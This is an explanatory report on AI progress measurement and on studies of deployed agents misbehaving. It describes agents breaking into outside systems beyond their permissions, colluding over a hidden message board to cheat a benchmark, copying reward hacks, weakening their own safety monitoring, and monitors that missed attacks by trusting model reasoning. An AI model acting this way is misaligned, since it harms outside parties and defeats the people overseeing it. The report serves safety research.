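Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 1.8 times faster, the researcher does the whole job about 1.3 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8)). OpenAI makes a similar point about its own figures. Its researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the work hardest to automate takes up a growing share of their effort, and computing power also limits them. Newsroom America mentions a METR assessment from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published assessment is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

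### Naam's argument from company data

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's internal data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compares agents' 80% time horizons, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. An estimate based on METR's data puts this horizon at 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap widened between June and October. Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks.

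The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. It is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* to compare models over periods in which individual benchmarks saturate. An overall score can be a poor guide to a time horizon on software tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the index can also become a large error in the estimated horizon.

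The largest ratios also compare the best model from any company with the agents that OpenAI and Google use internally. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Impossible tasks could explain much of what remains, because they sharply lower an 80% horizon. Take again the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and suppose that 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all its tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). METR's formula gives a 94% horizon of 15 minutes, so the agent's 80% horizon across all tasks falls from 2 hours to 15 minutes, although the agent is no less capable. Its 50% horizon falls only to about 9 hours. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

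Naam discusses three objections in an addendum: that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks are impossible. Naam also wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would help settle whether Anthropic is far ahead.

A large gap remains even without the index or the 80% threshold. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on delegated work is probably between two and three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, more than ten times as long. Naam is therefore probably right that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart implies, though 133 times overstates the difference.

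The argument that real-world progress is much slower has less support. Slow growth might be explained by researchers delegating harder and harder work, but not by a fixed share of impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks also show rapid improvement. If the slope is the same as in the example above, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% at a given task length means that the 50% horizon grew nearly fivefold between March and the autumn. That is about as fast as the doubling every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks, though a steeper curve would give slower growth.

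## Measuring how often and how badly agents misbehave

An agent that works for days without supervision has many chances to do something its user never permitted. Researchers estimate how often this happens and how much harm it causes by studying records of real incidents and running experiments designed to elicit misbehavior. They also test how much damage an agent could do if it tried.

### What incident records contain

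An incident is a recorded case in which an agent took an unintended or harmful action outside its permissions. A usable record covers the agent's task, its permissions, what it did, the harm, how long it took someone to notice, and how many runs the case came from. A reader needs the permissions to tell disobedience from a vague instruction, and the number of runs to calculate a rate.

Anthropic's account of an incident with Claude Opus 4.7 includes nearly all of this. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. The prompt also did not list the systems the model could attack. The model came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded the company's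 user records and deleted an account. The same company was the target in four runs, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

Many public cases are less detailed. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the table, the Medicare case comes from Information Age, the police tip from Fortune, and the wiki case from Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

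| Agent | Outcome | Scale | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | Broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July | About 700 agents | OpenAI, in July |
| OpenAI agents | Made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May | Unknown | Outside researchers, in September |
| OpenAI agent | Breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June | One agent | Government learned of it in September |
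| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | One run | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered a real company's user data | Four runs | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped on realising they were real | One run | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside system in January and read one person's data | One run | Anthropic, in September |
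| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders in July | One tip, marked as spam | Anthropic, after about two months |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported another case on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

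Developers disclosed most of these cases themselves, sometimes late. According to Engadget, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI replied that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would work.

Developers also miss cases. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search and overlooked the Opus 4.6 incident, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. One of its automatic monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classified the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

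Public databases do little to fill these gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that the databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The summary of the OpenAI case in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is AI-generated and omits the number of runs.

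### Why incident counts are not rates

Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Adding the Opus 4.6 run brings the total to seven, or one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the second search. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the second search also covered much other work, including training. A company can't use either rate to predict how often an agent will misbehave on the company's own tasks.

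Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but the difference may only mean that Anthropic published more. METR adds that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Testing before release has the opposite problem, since the number of runs is known but may be too small. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, and a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 failures in a million runs.

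As a rule of thumb, an agent that completes n runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3/n. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, and even a perfect score on that many would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 18,000.

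This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely. The second assumption failed badly in the Hugging Face incident.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face incident

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and meant to keep them apart. Some agents found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the benchmark. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate, and they reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

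Agents were much more likely to attack Hugging Face if they had seen the board. The 700 attackers were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had started. But of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack began, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many already believed their tasks were impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into by the required route.

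For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, unpaid investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its terms excluded the security damage, the company's safeguards, and how the behaviour arose in training. There was so much text that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. They could not rule out that it misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

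Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for its own four incidents. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers cannot tell from an incident what the same agents would have done without the message board, so they need experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work.

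The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model behind about 80% of the agents. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
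| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to treat the label as permission to cheat. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. But agents also copied rejected cheats, probably because honest code kept failing and they could see that the cheat passed.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The timing of a warning also mattered. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

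It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of thumb above, its cheating rate in such cases could still be as high as about 3.6%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

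### Why teams can act less safely than one agent

Agents in a team may also neglect safety without copying anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

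The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would already cost an average of $1,080 per test patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

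On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result on one task, or from a single agent, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher among runs that were alike in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

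Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. The experiments covered only Claude models. They also used a single agent's choice between safety and cost as the standard, and a hospital might use a different one.

### Testing how much damage an agent could do

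On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practice attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

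Twelve runs are enough here because the models succeeded every time. An agent with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in.

The attack was also easier because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that these agents can compromise a fairly well-protected network without human help. It does not show how they would fare against an alert security team, or how often they would attack a network unprompted.

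GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, using fake identities and malicious code (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Anthropic built a simulation, based on its own incidents, in which the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it.

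### Misaligned aims, over-persistence or faulty tests

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the incidents are mainly failures of containment. Anthropic at first took a similar view, blaming the configuration error and saying that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that account and now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models explained away contrary evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. But it found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task.

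OpenAI has suggested that over-persistence, an excessive drive to finish a task, might explain two other cases, in which agents weakened their own safety monitoring. It told ABC News in October that it had no satisfying explanation.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If a faulty test misled an agent, clear evidence that the target is real should stop the misbehavior. An over-persistent agent should misbehave mostly when it cannot finish its task honestly. An agent with misaligned aims should also misbehave when its task is easy or already complete, and might pursue the same end across unrelated tasks.

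Anthropic tested the first prediction by rerunning models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Proof that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and those actions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed it had permission, so clearer instructions would probably have prevented the attack.

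Mythos 5's behavior fits over-persistence better than a simple mistake about its surroundings. When shown pieces of evidence from its own run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly done so for only about 1%. At one decision point, stronger evidence raised how often it said the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. It abandoned its route only when told outright that the target was live. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

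Over-persistence only partly explains the Hugging Face incident. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which fits that explanation. But some later risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. They may have done this because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

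Simulations cannot easily settle this question. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that would harm only fake targets from one that reasons its way to the false conclusion that real targets are fake. Giving the same agents solvable versions of the same tasks would be more informative, because over-persistence should mostly disappear when the tasks can be solved.

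Training experiments can also help trace the cause. None of Anthropic's production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Learning to cheat in training is therefore a plausible cause of the real attack. Checking this would require OpenAI's training records, which the independent review did not cover.
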